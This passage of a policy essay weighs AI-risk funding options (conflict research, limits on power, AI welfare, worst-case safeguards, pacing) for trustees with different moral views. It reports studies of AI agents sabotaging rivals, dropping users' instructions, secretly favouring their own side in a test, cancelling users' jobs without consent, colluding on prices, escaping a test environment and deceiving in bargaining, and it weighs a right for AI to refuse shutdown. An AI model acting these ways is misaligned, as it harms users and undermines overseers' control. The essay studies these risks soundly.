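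They can't just share what they know, because each gains by exaggerating. Suppose A doesn't know whether a war would cost B 10 or 40. A tough B, with the lower cost, expects 40 from fighting, and a weak B expects 10. If A offers 40, both types accept and A keeps 60. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and A keeps 90, but a tough B fights and A expects only 40. The low offer is better for A on average as long as the chance that B is tough is below 60%. If that chance is between 50% and 60%, A's best choice given its information leads to war more than half the time. A tough B can't prevent this by announcing that it is tough, since a weak B would say the same to get 40 instead of 10.

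Fearon's other reason is that the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance next year, when B will be stronger. A would then expect 10 from fighting, so B could force it to accept about that much. Fighting today is worth 40 to A. B would promise to leave A with 45, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this to the race for advanced AI and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

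Conflict over indivisible stakes is also a commitment problem. If A and B both want sole control of a system that nobody can divide, they could toss a coin for it, which would be worth 50 to each on average, compared with 40 from fighting. But the loser of the toss would have nothing and could still expect 40 from a war, so it would have a reason to reject the result.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on Fearon's account. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI capable enough to act for itself across many fields. Clifton adds that two such systems might make incompatible commitments. Before learning what the other has done, each might commit to accepting no less than 60. Either commitment could be a sensible gamble, but the two minimums add up to 120.

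Some preferences, such as spite, make every one of these problems worse. If A and B each subtract half of their rival's gains from their own, each will hold out for about 47 instead of 40, so the range of possible deals shrinks from 20 points to about 7. If they subtract all of their rival's gains, only an equal split is left.

### Why smarter or more obedient AI may not be enough

Advanced AI systems might have ways to make peace that people lack. Two systems could let each other inspect copies of themselves, which would make bluffing difficult. They could also jointly build a successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty.

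Clifton doubts that these methods would always be available in time. Early systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can redesign themselves, and a system that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind its rivals. Some systems may also be too complex for others to check. Inspection doesn't fully solve the problem of incompatible commitments, because a system may have to commit before it knows what its rival will do. Agreeing on a fallback procedure for clashing demands could help.

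Even if AI systems follow their overseers' intentions, known as intent alignment, they could start a war that the overseers would have rejected on reflection, so separate technical work on conflict may still be needed. A system could bargain badly or misjudge how much risk its overseers would accept, and a crisis might move too fast for it to ask them. Its advice might also have distorted their judgement over the years. Or they might have approved a design early on that cannot prove its intentions to rivals, and find out too late to replace it. If the overseers want the war, the problem is political and this kind of technical work won't solve it.

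Research on conflict could also help if intent alignment fails. Suppose a system in training can earn 3 points while its rival also earns 3, or earn 2 points and leave the rival with none. Developers who select for beating the rival, rather than for high scores, favour the second choice. Over many rounds, that could produce spite, whatever other goals the system ended up with. Developers can stop rewarding rivalry even if they don't know how to give a system the right goals. Teaching a system subtle lessons about when to make commitments seems less likely to work if it doesn't share its developers' goals.

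Two kinds of technical work therefore seem to add the most to ordinary alignment research. One is guidance for people who oversee obedient systems, for example on which commitments to avoid early on and which reasoning about threats to discourage. The other is research into what makes AI systems spiteful or too willing to take risks. Both are part of cooperative AI research, which studies how AI systems with different goals can reach and keep agreements.

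A sceptical trustee could object that future AI assistants will do this research faster. The objection is stronger if, as Lifland and colleagues expect, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers arrives in 2027. Much of the theory can then probably wait, but choices about how to train systems now can't, and neither can plans to prevent rash commitments in the first months after powerful systems arrive. The research group should say which of its questions can't wait.

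### When AI agents have to share

AI agents already share resources on behalf of different people, so researchers can study some of these problems on a small scale. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users wanted more than a shared resource could provide. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that acted for all the users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. The table shows how close two Claude models came to the best possible result in three of the four settings.

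| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for code changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

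Much of this was disorganisation and had little in common with Fearon's wars. When four agents shared the computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but when sixteen shared it, only 10% did. In the group bookings, agents almost always sent the special request to whichever agent placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they simply ran them again. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the coordinator. Companies that sell such agents have good commercial reasons to fix these problems, so a foundation probably doesn't need to pay for the fixes.

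GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A trustee who cares only about the total benefit might approve, but the fourth trustee would object on behalf of the users whose jobs were cancelled.

Agents with a common goal can also behave worse in a group than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 cases, the fewest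 that would meet the 95% target, would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a lone agent did. The gaps for the two weakest models were only 1 and 5 points. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from a single test.

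Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished software or fix the problems they found. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification. Earlier work from Anthropic found that teams of AI agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did, so agents can evidently get along well and still do harm together.

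Similar agents can get in each other's way without any hostility. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a choice between two roads. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

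In *Social Priors* (2026), five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons, and the remaining stock doubles each month up to that limit. Together they could catch 600 tons in a year by taking 50 tons a month, but only 100 tons if they emptied the lake in the first month. Replacing one of the five with a more prosocial or antisocial agent changed the result for the whole group, so one developer's choices can affect other developers' users.

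### When their goals clash

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down a rival's work. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of their episodes, while in most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

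Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a speed contest between the languages. The losers accepted the result and didn't go back to fighting, which overcame the commitment problem. But they also dropped their users' instructions, and the users had never agreed to a contest. One agent had privately looked for a test that seemed neutral but would favour its own language.

Bargaining experiments suggest that textbook remedies for conflict, such as giving agents more information to help them find a deal, have side effects. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), agents with full information made final offers in 17 of 30 negotiations between copies of the same model, compared with 5 of 30 when information was coarse. They raised their demands in 13 of those 17 negotiations and in 2 of those 5. Full information did prevent one basic mistake, as Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making deal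 13 times when information was limited and never when it was complete.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training models to get the best bargaining results made them deceptive across several training set-ups. It also cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem that, if both sides have private information, no voluntary scheme that makes honesty each side's best strategy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place. Enforceable contracts might solve the commitment problem, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops ways for AI agents to write their own. Its tests show that agents perform poorly in asymmetric settings, which is a worry because rival AI systems may differ greatly in power.

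In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, with options ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Opponents backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included threats as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

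Payne also reports that models escalated faster when they trusted each other's statements, but this is based on only three games in which models played copies of themselves. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with high credibility, escalated to the nuclear level by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 with equally high credibility played for 40 turns. Three games are too few to support a general rule, but they show that high credibility doesn't always prevent escalation.

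### What small fights can show about large ones

Such experiments can show that a failure is possible and that some change in the set-up makes it rarer, but not how likely superhuman systems are to go to war. Payne's models were playing the role of national leaders in a game with a winner, and might choose differently if real cities appeared to be at stake. Current agents also can't do the things most central to the theory, such as building a successor that is bound to honour a treaty.

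Behaviour also depends heavily on how the game is set up. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, mostly because it escalated far more readily. A laboratory that tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it peaceful.

Results go out of date quickly too. If each new model makes peace more readily, as the truces suggest, a grant for conflict reduction adds less than it seems to. But the sepsis gap was largest for the most capable model, so the trustees can't count on this trend. The research group could learn more by training some models without rewarding them for beating rivals, then testing whether they are less spiteful in unfamiliar games, against other companies' models and with more to gain. Success would support the theory about where spite comes from, but the chance of a real war would still be unknown.

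### Better bargaining can also serve threats

Clifton warns that making commitments somewhat more credible could increase the harm from conflict, because credible threats are more tempting to make. Suppose someone demands 20 and threatens to do 100 worth of harm. A victim who sees a 10% chance that the threat is real expects to lose only 10 by refusing, so she refuses, and making the threat is pointless. If new commitment tools raise the chance to 50%, she expects to lose 50 by refusing. Most victims in her position then give in, so more people make threats. If one victim in ten still refuses on principle, each threat causes 5 units of harm on average, where before there was none.

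If both sides had perfect commitment tools, victims could commit to never giving in, and threats might become pointless again. But a research programme would produce partial improvements long before it produced perfect tools, and the threatener might get them first. This should worry the treasurer most, because the most effective threat against a compassionate opponent may be to create extreme suffering.

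One proposed remedy is for developers to give an AI system a surrogate goal, so that it responds to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseers really value. A threatener could then get the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds, and nobody would suffer if the bargaining failed. The fourth trustee might still object that this leaves extortion as profitable as before.

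### Cooperation against people

AI systems that cooperate well with each other may also cooperate against humans. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board while attacking the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were. In an experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold the same product. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny through public listings.

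Anderson thinks developers have a difficult balance to strike. Training agents as subordinates in a team may make them too ready to follow other agents. Training them to compete can produce lies, threats and illegal cartels, as Anthropic saw in a simulated vending business. And many safety plans use one AI system to watch another, which fails if the two can make a deal.

For the chair and the secretary, this could mean that reducing conflict makes a takeover easier, because several weak systems might together manage what none could alone. The treasurer might be less troubled, because if humans are going to lose control anyway, she would probably prefer AI systems that have made peace to ones that torture minds to win a war. The research group could reduce the danger by focusing on agreements that humans can read and cancel, though this would give up some of the speed and secrecy that make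 agreements useful in a crisis.

### Peace on whose terms

A peaceful settlement can also be unjust. If A would win a war 90% of the time, it expects 80 from fighting and B expects nothing, so A would accept only a deal that gives it at least 80. The terms depend on who is stronger, regardless of who has the better claim. The example also leaves out anyone who lives on the prize.

Baumann wants to prevent both destructive wars and a permanent totalitarian regime, but these aims can conflict. Suppose two dictators with AI armies divide the world and build an AI system to enforce their treaty forever. The secretary would welcome this because it would prevent a war and save lives. The fourth trustee would see billions of people bound by terms they never accepted and can't escape. The chair and the treasurer would also have reason to worry if the treaty locked in poor values or left nobody able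 to stop cruelty.

Letting later generations renegotiate would make such a peace less oppressive but also less credible, because a side that expects to grow stronger could use renegotiation to demand more. Researchers can't remove this tradeoff by making AI systems better bargainers. They could at least study treaties that require the consent of the people affected before each renewal, and test how often such treaties collapse.

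### Applying the toy model

In the toy model of robust decision making, the survival chance starts at s = 0.8, a share p = 0.1 of surviving futures are terrible, and w is the weight given to suffering relative to happiness. Suppose the grant for conflict research raises s to 0.81 by preventing wars that would have ended in extinction. Very small changes in p then determine whether the grant passes for every w.

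| p after the grant | Chance of a good future | Chance of a terrible future | Does harm if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 72.82% | 8.18% | 4.5 |
| 0.100 | 72.90% | 8.10% | 9 |
| 0.099 | 72.98% | 8.02% | 52 |
| 0.098 | 73.06% | 7.94% | no limit |

Without the grant, the chances are 72% and 8%. In the row for 0.099, the fall in p is too small to offset the rise in s. To pass at every value of w, the grant has to lower p to about 0.0988 or less. In the top row, better commitment tools have made threats slightly more common, and the grant does harm by the standards of anyone who sets w above 4.5.

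Nobody can measure p to three decimal places, so the trustees will never know which row applies, but they can ask what the project would change. Removing spite from training and giving AI systems surrogate goals should mostly lower p, with little effect on s. General improvements in bargaining or commitment could put the grant in any row.

The treasurer could therefore support the grant on condition that the money goes to the work that lowers p. This would remove most of the benefit for the chair, because if p falls to 0.098 and s stays at 0.8, the chance of a good future rises by only 0.16 percentage points, compared with 1.06 in the bottom row. The fourth trustee would need a different condition, such as a rule that the group won't help design agreements that bind people without their consent.

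## Other candidates: limits on power, AI welfare, worst-case safeguards and pacing

The lawyers' campaign to limit concentrated power addresses the fourth trustee's worry about agreements that bind people without their consent. The other trustees have their own reasons to support it.

### Curbs on concentrated power

Dictators have always needed soldiers to fire on crowds and officials to carry out orders, and coups sometimes fail because too many of them refuse. If AI systems do this work, people can no longer prevent it by refusing. In a 2025 report for Forethought on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to power. Leaders could openly replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI for itself and use it to out-plan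 and out-hack everyone else. Their proposed remedies include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving more than one body access to the strongest systems.

An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 gives some evidence that audits can work. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others also had its training data and its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Outside auditors therefore probably need much more access than customers have. A government that wanted to hide a loyalty in a model would also try harder than the researchers did.

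David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that leaders' personalities deserve attention of their own. They worry about people who combine traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and sadism, and point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao. With advanced AI, such a ruler might never die or lose power. They propose, among other things, research into tests for these traits that people can't fake. Suppose 1% of candidates for high office are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 candidates, it flags 8 dangerous people and about 50 harmless ones. If 10% are dangerous, as may be true of people who seek absolute power, it flags 80 dangerous people and 45 harmless ones. The fourth trustee would object to barring so many innocent people from office, though she might accept a flag as a reason to look more closely at a candidate.

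The secretary supports limits on power because they protect living people from oppression. The chair fears a ruler whose mediocre values would last forever. The worst futures the treasurer imagines include one where a sadist has absolute power, though she still fears that spreading power out would lead to more conflict.

Supporters of three of the four views could accept a benevolent autocrat in principle, because they judge a government by how lives go under it. Only the rights-based view includes an entitlement to self-government even if a kind ruler would govern better. In practice, supporters of the other three should demand great confidence in the ruler. Suppose an autocracy is worth 1 under a good ruler and 0 under a bad one, and a society with divided power is worth 0.6. The autocracy is better only if the chance of a good ruler is above 60%. If autocracy under a bad ruler is worth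 −5, the chance has to be above 93%, and at −20, above 98%. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about a person who wants absolute power, or about that person's successors.

Limits on power can make dangerous AI harder to contain. If each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. In an emergency, there may also be no time to consult a committee. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. However, competition also increases the number of developers who could make a mistake.

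The lawyers can avoid much of this conflict by dividing control over each system instead of increasing the number of systems. For example, a law could require several officials to approve an order to a military AI system and let any one of them shut the system down. The chair and the secretary should prefer this to a rule that spreads the strongest models as widely as possible.

### Room for moral reflection

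A ruler, parliament or treaty with fixed values is dangerous partly because those values may be wrong. Some people therefore want to keep society able to correct its values, for example by designing treaties that expire, postponing irreversible decisions such as who owns other planets, and building AI tools that help people examine moral arguments. Developers could also train AI systems to treat difficult philosophical questions cautiously and leave them to people.

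The simplest version of the argument assumes that one moral view is right and that careful thought can reveal it. A society that keeps thinking should then end up acting on that view. Each trustee believes her own view is right, so each should expect to benefit.

But reflection may lead people to values that a trustee rejects. Suppose the treasurer thinks her view has a 5% chance of guiding the future if today's leaders fix their values now, and a 20% chance if people go on reflecting. She should support reflection, but it still leaves an 80% chance that people settle on another view, perhaps one that tolerates a little torment in a huge and mostly happy civilisation. She would rather fix a ban on creating extreme suffering first and leave everything else open. The fourth trustee might want to fix a list of basic rights too, although she also values reflection in itself, as part of self-government.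 But if every trustee fixes what she cares about most, people will have little left to decide through reflection.

The evidence that moral views will converge is weak. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 32% favoured deontology, which is based on duties, 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. They disagree despite having spent careers thinking about such questions. More time and better tools might still bring them together, but if most people used the same AI assistant to think about ethics, their agreement might only reflect how one company had trained it.

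The secretary has the least to gain, since the people she cares about could die before the process ends. She would oppose it if it delayed medical progress.

### AI welfare

Developers began taking practical steps on AI welfare in 2025. Anthropic announced a research programme in April, and in August it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the model should think and behave, treats the model's moral status as an open question.

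It is still unclear whether any of this benefits anyone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the research organisation Eleos AI interviewed the model about its welfare and warned that such self-reports are easy to influence. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, gave a 15–20% probability of being conscious under various prompts. Models learn from human writing about feelings, so they could produce such answers whether or not they feel anything.

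Experiments on a model's internal activity are more informative. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the activity pattern for a concept into models and asked them whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. So a model's reports can sometimes reflect its internal states, but a model may be able to report a state without consciously experiencing it.

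Moral views rank AI welfare work very differently because some of them multiply by the number of minds. Suppose a company runs ten million copies of a model, with a 1% chance that they can suffer. Someone who multiplies that chance by the number of copies gets 100,000 expected sufferers, and would be a thousand times more concerned if there were a thousand times more copies. Someone who counts only humans gets zero however many copies there are. Someone who counts every mind that exists now should care about the copies running today but hardly at all about the trillions that someone might build later.

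The chair counts the happiness of machines as well as their suffering, so for her the work also concerns how good a digital civilisation could be. The fourth trustee's judgement depends on whether AI systems can be persons. If they can, owning and deleting them may violate their rights, whatever the benefits to others. Otherwise they have no such rights, although she may still object to cruelty.

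The secretary has the strongest objection, and the chair shares part of it. Safety researchers monitor models, retrain them, shut them down and deceive them to see how they behave. A right to refuse such treatment would protect hostile systems as well as harmless ones. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that work on model welfare is premature and could strengthen people's false belief that their chatbots are conscious.

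A measure is low-regret if it has only small downsides on every moral view, even if AI systems turn out to feel nothing. Keeping old models does well by this standard. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Storing it costs about $480 a year at two cents per gigabyte a month, although the company also has to protect it from thieves. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation also has little downside, because the user can start another. Developers could also avoid training models to insist that they do or don't have feelings, which would make the models' statements about themselves more useful as evidence.

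An AI's right to refuse shutdown fails the test. If the system is hostile, the chair and the secretary could lose everything they care about. The treasurer would be torn, because the rule might protect either a mind that could suffer or one that causes suffering. The fourth trustee would first want to know whether the system is a person. A ban on deceptive safety tests fails for similar reasons.

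The cheap measures also mostly avoid the need for a common scale. People can see that $480 is a small price for a possible safeguard without deciding how a unit of machine suffering compares with a human life. Large grants for AI welfare research require that comparison, because the same money could pay for tests that might save human lives.

### Safeguards against worst cases

A failing AI system might one day create minds that suffer, even if nobody knows whether today's models can. Worst-case safeguards would make such a system useless when it fails, instead of letting it cause suffering.

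One design comes from an idea by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Let V be the value that the makers want a system to create, and N the number of some harmless and pointless object, such as a tiny cube with a particular pattern on it. The makers give the system the goal

U = V − 1,000N.

A working system makes no cubes. If an error reverses the sign of the whole goal, the system maximises 1,000N − V. Making a cube then adds a thousand times as much to its score as a unit of harm, so as long as a cube takes no more resources, the system fills space with cubes and leaves people's values alone. But this protection would fail if an error reversed only V, and the system might remove the cube term if it could edit its own goals. Today's models also learn their goals from examples and contain no such formula.

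Research on current models shows why reversed goals deserve attention. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Although the training examples covered only code, the model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes stated that AI should enslave humans. Saying cruel things is very different from creating suffering minds, but researchers can use such models to test which changes in training prevent this kind of failure.

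Whether the chair should see these safeguards as worthwhile insurance or a diversion depends on the resources they require. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI leaves the future empty and a 1% chance that it creates torment. If she counts a terrible future as being as bad as a good one is good, shifting one percentage point of probability from torment to emptiness is worth as much to her as shifting one from emptiness to a good future. The safeguards can therefore gain her at most 1 unit of value, compared with 20 from preventing the empty futures. For a treasurer who gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness, the safeguards can gain up to 100 units, while preventing the empty futures still gains 20.

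The chair should fund a safeguard that takes a few engineers a month. If it would occupy the laboratory's best people for years, she would probably rather they worked on preventing the failure altogether. The secretary would reason similarly, because most of the possible victims do not exist yet, though some could be alive today. The fourth trustee has a more direct reason to support the safeguards. A company that exposes others to a risk of torment without their consent owes them at least reasonable precautions.

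### Agreements to slow down

All of this work takes time, and the heads of the leading companies now say they may not have enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thinks even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

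Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with employee-like access. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

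In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the proposal gives no figure for the first limit and leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that without common rules, cautious companies lose ground to the rest. As an example, it says that pausing work on its strongest models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, hurt its competitive position.

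The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Training lowers this number. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures and welcoming work on shared measures. But he pointed out that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code by rewarding success. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

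Companies also measure prediction on their own data and in their own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their heights. A limit that applied to every company would need a common test. Kaplan objects to the measure but shares the aim of preventing recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The trustees could fund better measures whoever is right about the need to slow down.

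The fourth trustee would ask who sets the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Limits written by the leading companies could protect them from competitors and concentrate power further. The trustee might support the same limits if an elected legislature set them.

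### What a delay costs

The secretary has the strongest objection to slowing down. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would give survivors very long lives but has a 10% chance of killing everyone at launch. If the death rate stays the same, a one-year delay is worth it for the people alive today if it lowers the risk to about 9.3% or less. A ten-year delay would have to lower it to about 2.7% or less. If the delay lasts more than about 14 years, even removing the risk entirely would not make up for the deaths during the delay.

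Bostrom gets shorter delays than this because his basic model gives everyone an average of 40 more years and the same chance of dying each year. That means 2.5% of people die annually, about three times the present rate. A one-year delay would then have to lower the risk from 10% to 7.7%. The 2.5% rate becomes more realistic over several decades, as the people alive today grow old, but it overstates how many would die during a short pause.

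Even so, he often favours a well-timed pause. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and slower after that. For people alive today, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years and comes after the system is built but before its full release. In many of his scenarios, they would benefit from faster development of the system.

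Amodei uses a similar argument to support slowing down now. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, whereas today's models provide plenty of useful evidence. He and Bostrom agree that time is most valuable when researchers have something relevant to study, but they disagree about whether that point has come. Researchers could investigate this by testing how well safety methods developed on one generation of models work on the next.

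Bostrom also models a series of safety tests during the pause. In this model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which is close to what Altman and Brockman propose. The tests are crude, because a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each one 80% of the time. They can expose very dangerous systems but can hardly tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if the company launches whatever the result.

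Among people alive today, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so giving priority to the worst off tends to favour speed. Bostrom considers an opposing view, that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. This would justify much longer delays, because the young could lose most of a normal life in a failed launch and nobody would gain much from living to 1,000. He rejects this view because old age might be very different if people stayed healthy.

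Medical progress without superintelligence would also make a delay less deadly. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. An agreement that slowed the most advanced AI but let companies use existing models in medicine could therefore suit the secretary better than a general pause.

On the chair's view, delay loses very little. If a good future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of it, so she would accept the delay if it cut the risk of losing that future by more than that. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who counts all future generations.

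The treasurer likes that slower development gives more time for safeguards against extreme suffering, and it could also give rivals fewer reasons to make rash threats. But if the delay makes human survival more likely, she has the same doubt about it as she has about preventing a takeover.

### Keeping options open

Supporters of a pause often say that it keeps options open, since people can launch superintelligence later but can't undo a catastrophe. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. The argument assumes that a pause can end. Bostrom warns that a temporary ban could become permanent in practice, which would deprive the chair of most of the future she hopes for. Hardware might also keep improving during the pause and lead to a sudden, more dangerous leap when the pause ended.

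Other side effects matter more to the remaining trustees. Enforcing a pause might require powerful controls that push society towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects, where a coup would be easier to prepare. If countries accused each other of cheating, the agreement might cause the conflict that the treasurer fears. The fourth trustee would also have to weigh the surveillance and the patients denied a possible cure against everyone else's right not to have the risk imposed on them.

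Governments can keep some options open without limiting the pace of AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. Their strategy draws on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The country would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that no state expects to gain much from attacking.

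This comes close to a robust strategy in RAND's original sense, because it does not depend on predicting when advanced AI will arrive. It delays no medicine, requires nobody to give up rights, and lowers the risk of a war that could kill people now or ruin the long-term future. But it is designed for conflict between states and does much less to protect against a company losing control of its own system. The treasurer would also want to know whether the new military tools could be used for threats as well as defence.

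Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, puts more weight on mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Mutual restraint needs a rival's cooperation, whereas a country can improve its resilience alone.

In the table, "mixed" means that a view gives serious reasons on both sides, or has little at stake.

| Candidate | Total | Suffering-focused | Present-generation | Rights-based |
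|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided control over powerful AI | Favourable | Mixed | Favourable | Favourable |
| Screening leaders for dangerous traits | Favourable | Favourable | Favourable | Mixed |
| Room for moral reflection | Favourable | Mixed | Mixed | Favourable |
| Cheap AI welfare measures | Favourable | Favourable | Mixed | Favourable |
| A right for AI to refuse shutdown | Opposed | Mixed | Opposed | Mixed |
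| Worst-case safeguards | Mixed | Favourable | Mixed | Favourable |
| Short pauses tied to safety tests | Favourable | Mixed | Favourable | Mixed |
| A pause of several decades | Mixed | Mixed | Opposed | Mixed |
| Resilience without speed limits | Favourable | Mixed | Favourable | Favourable |
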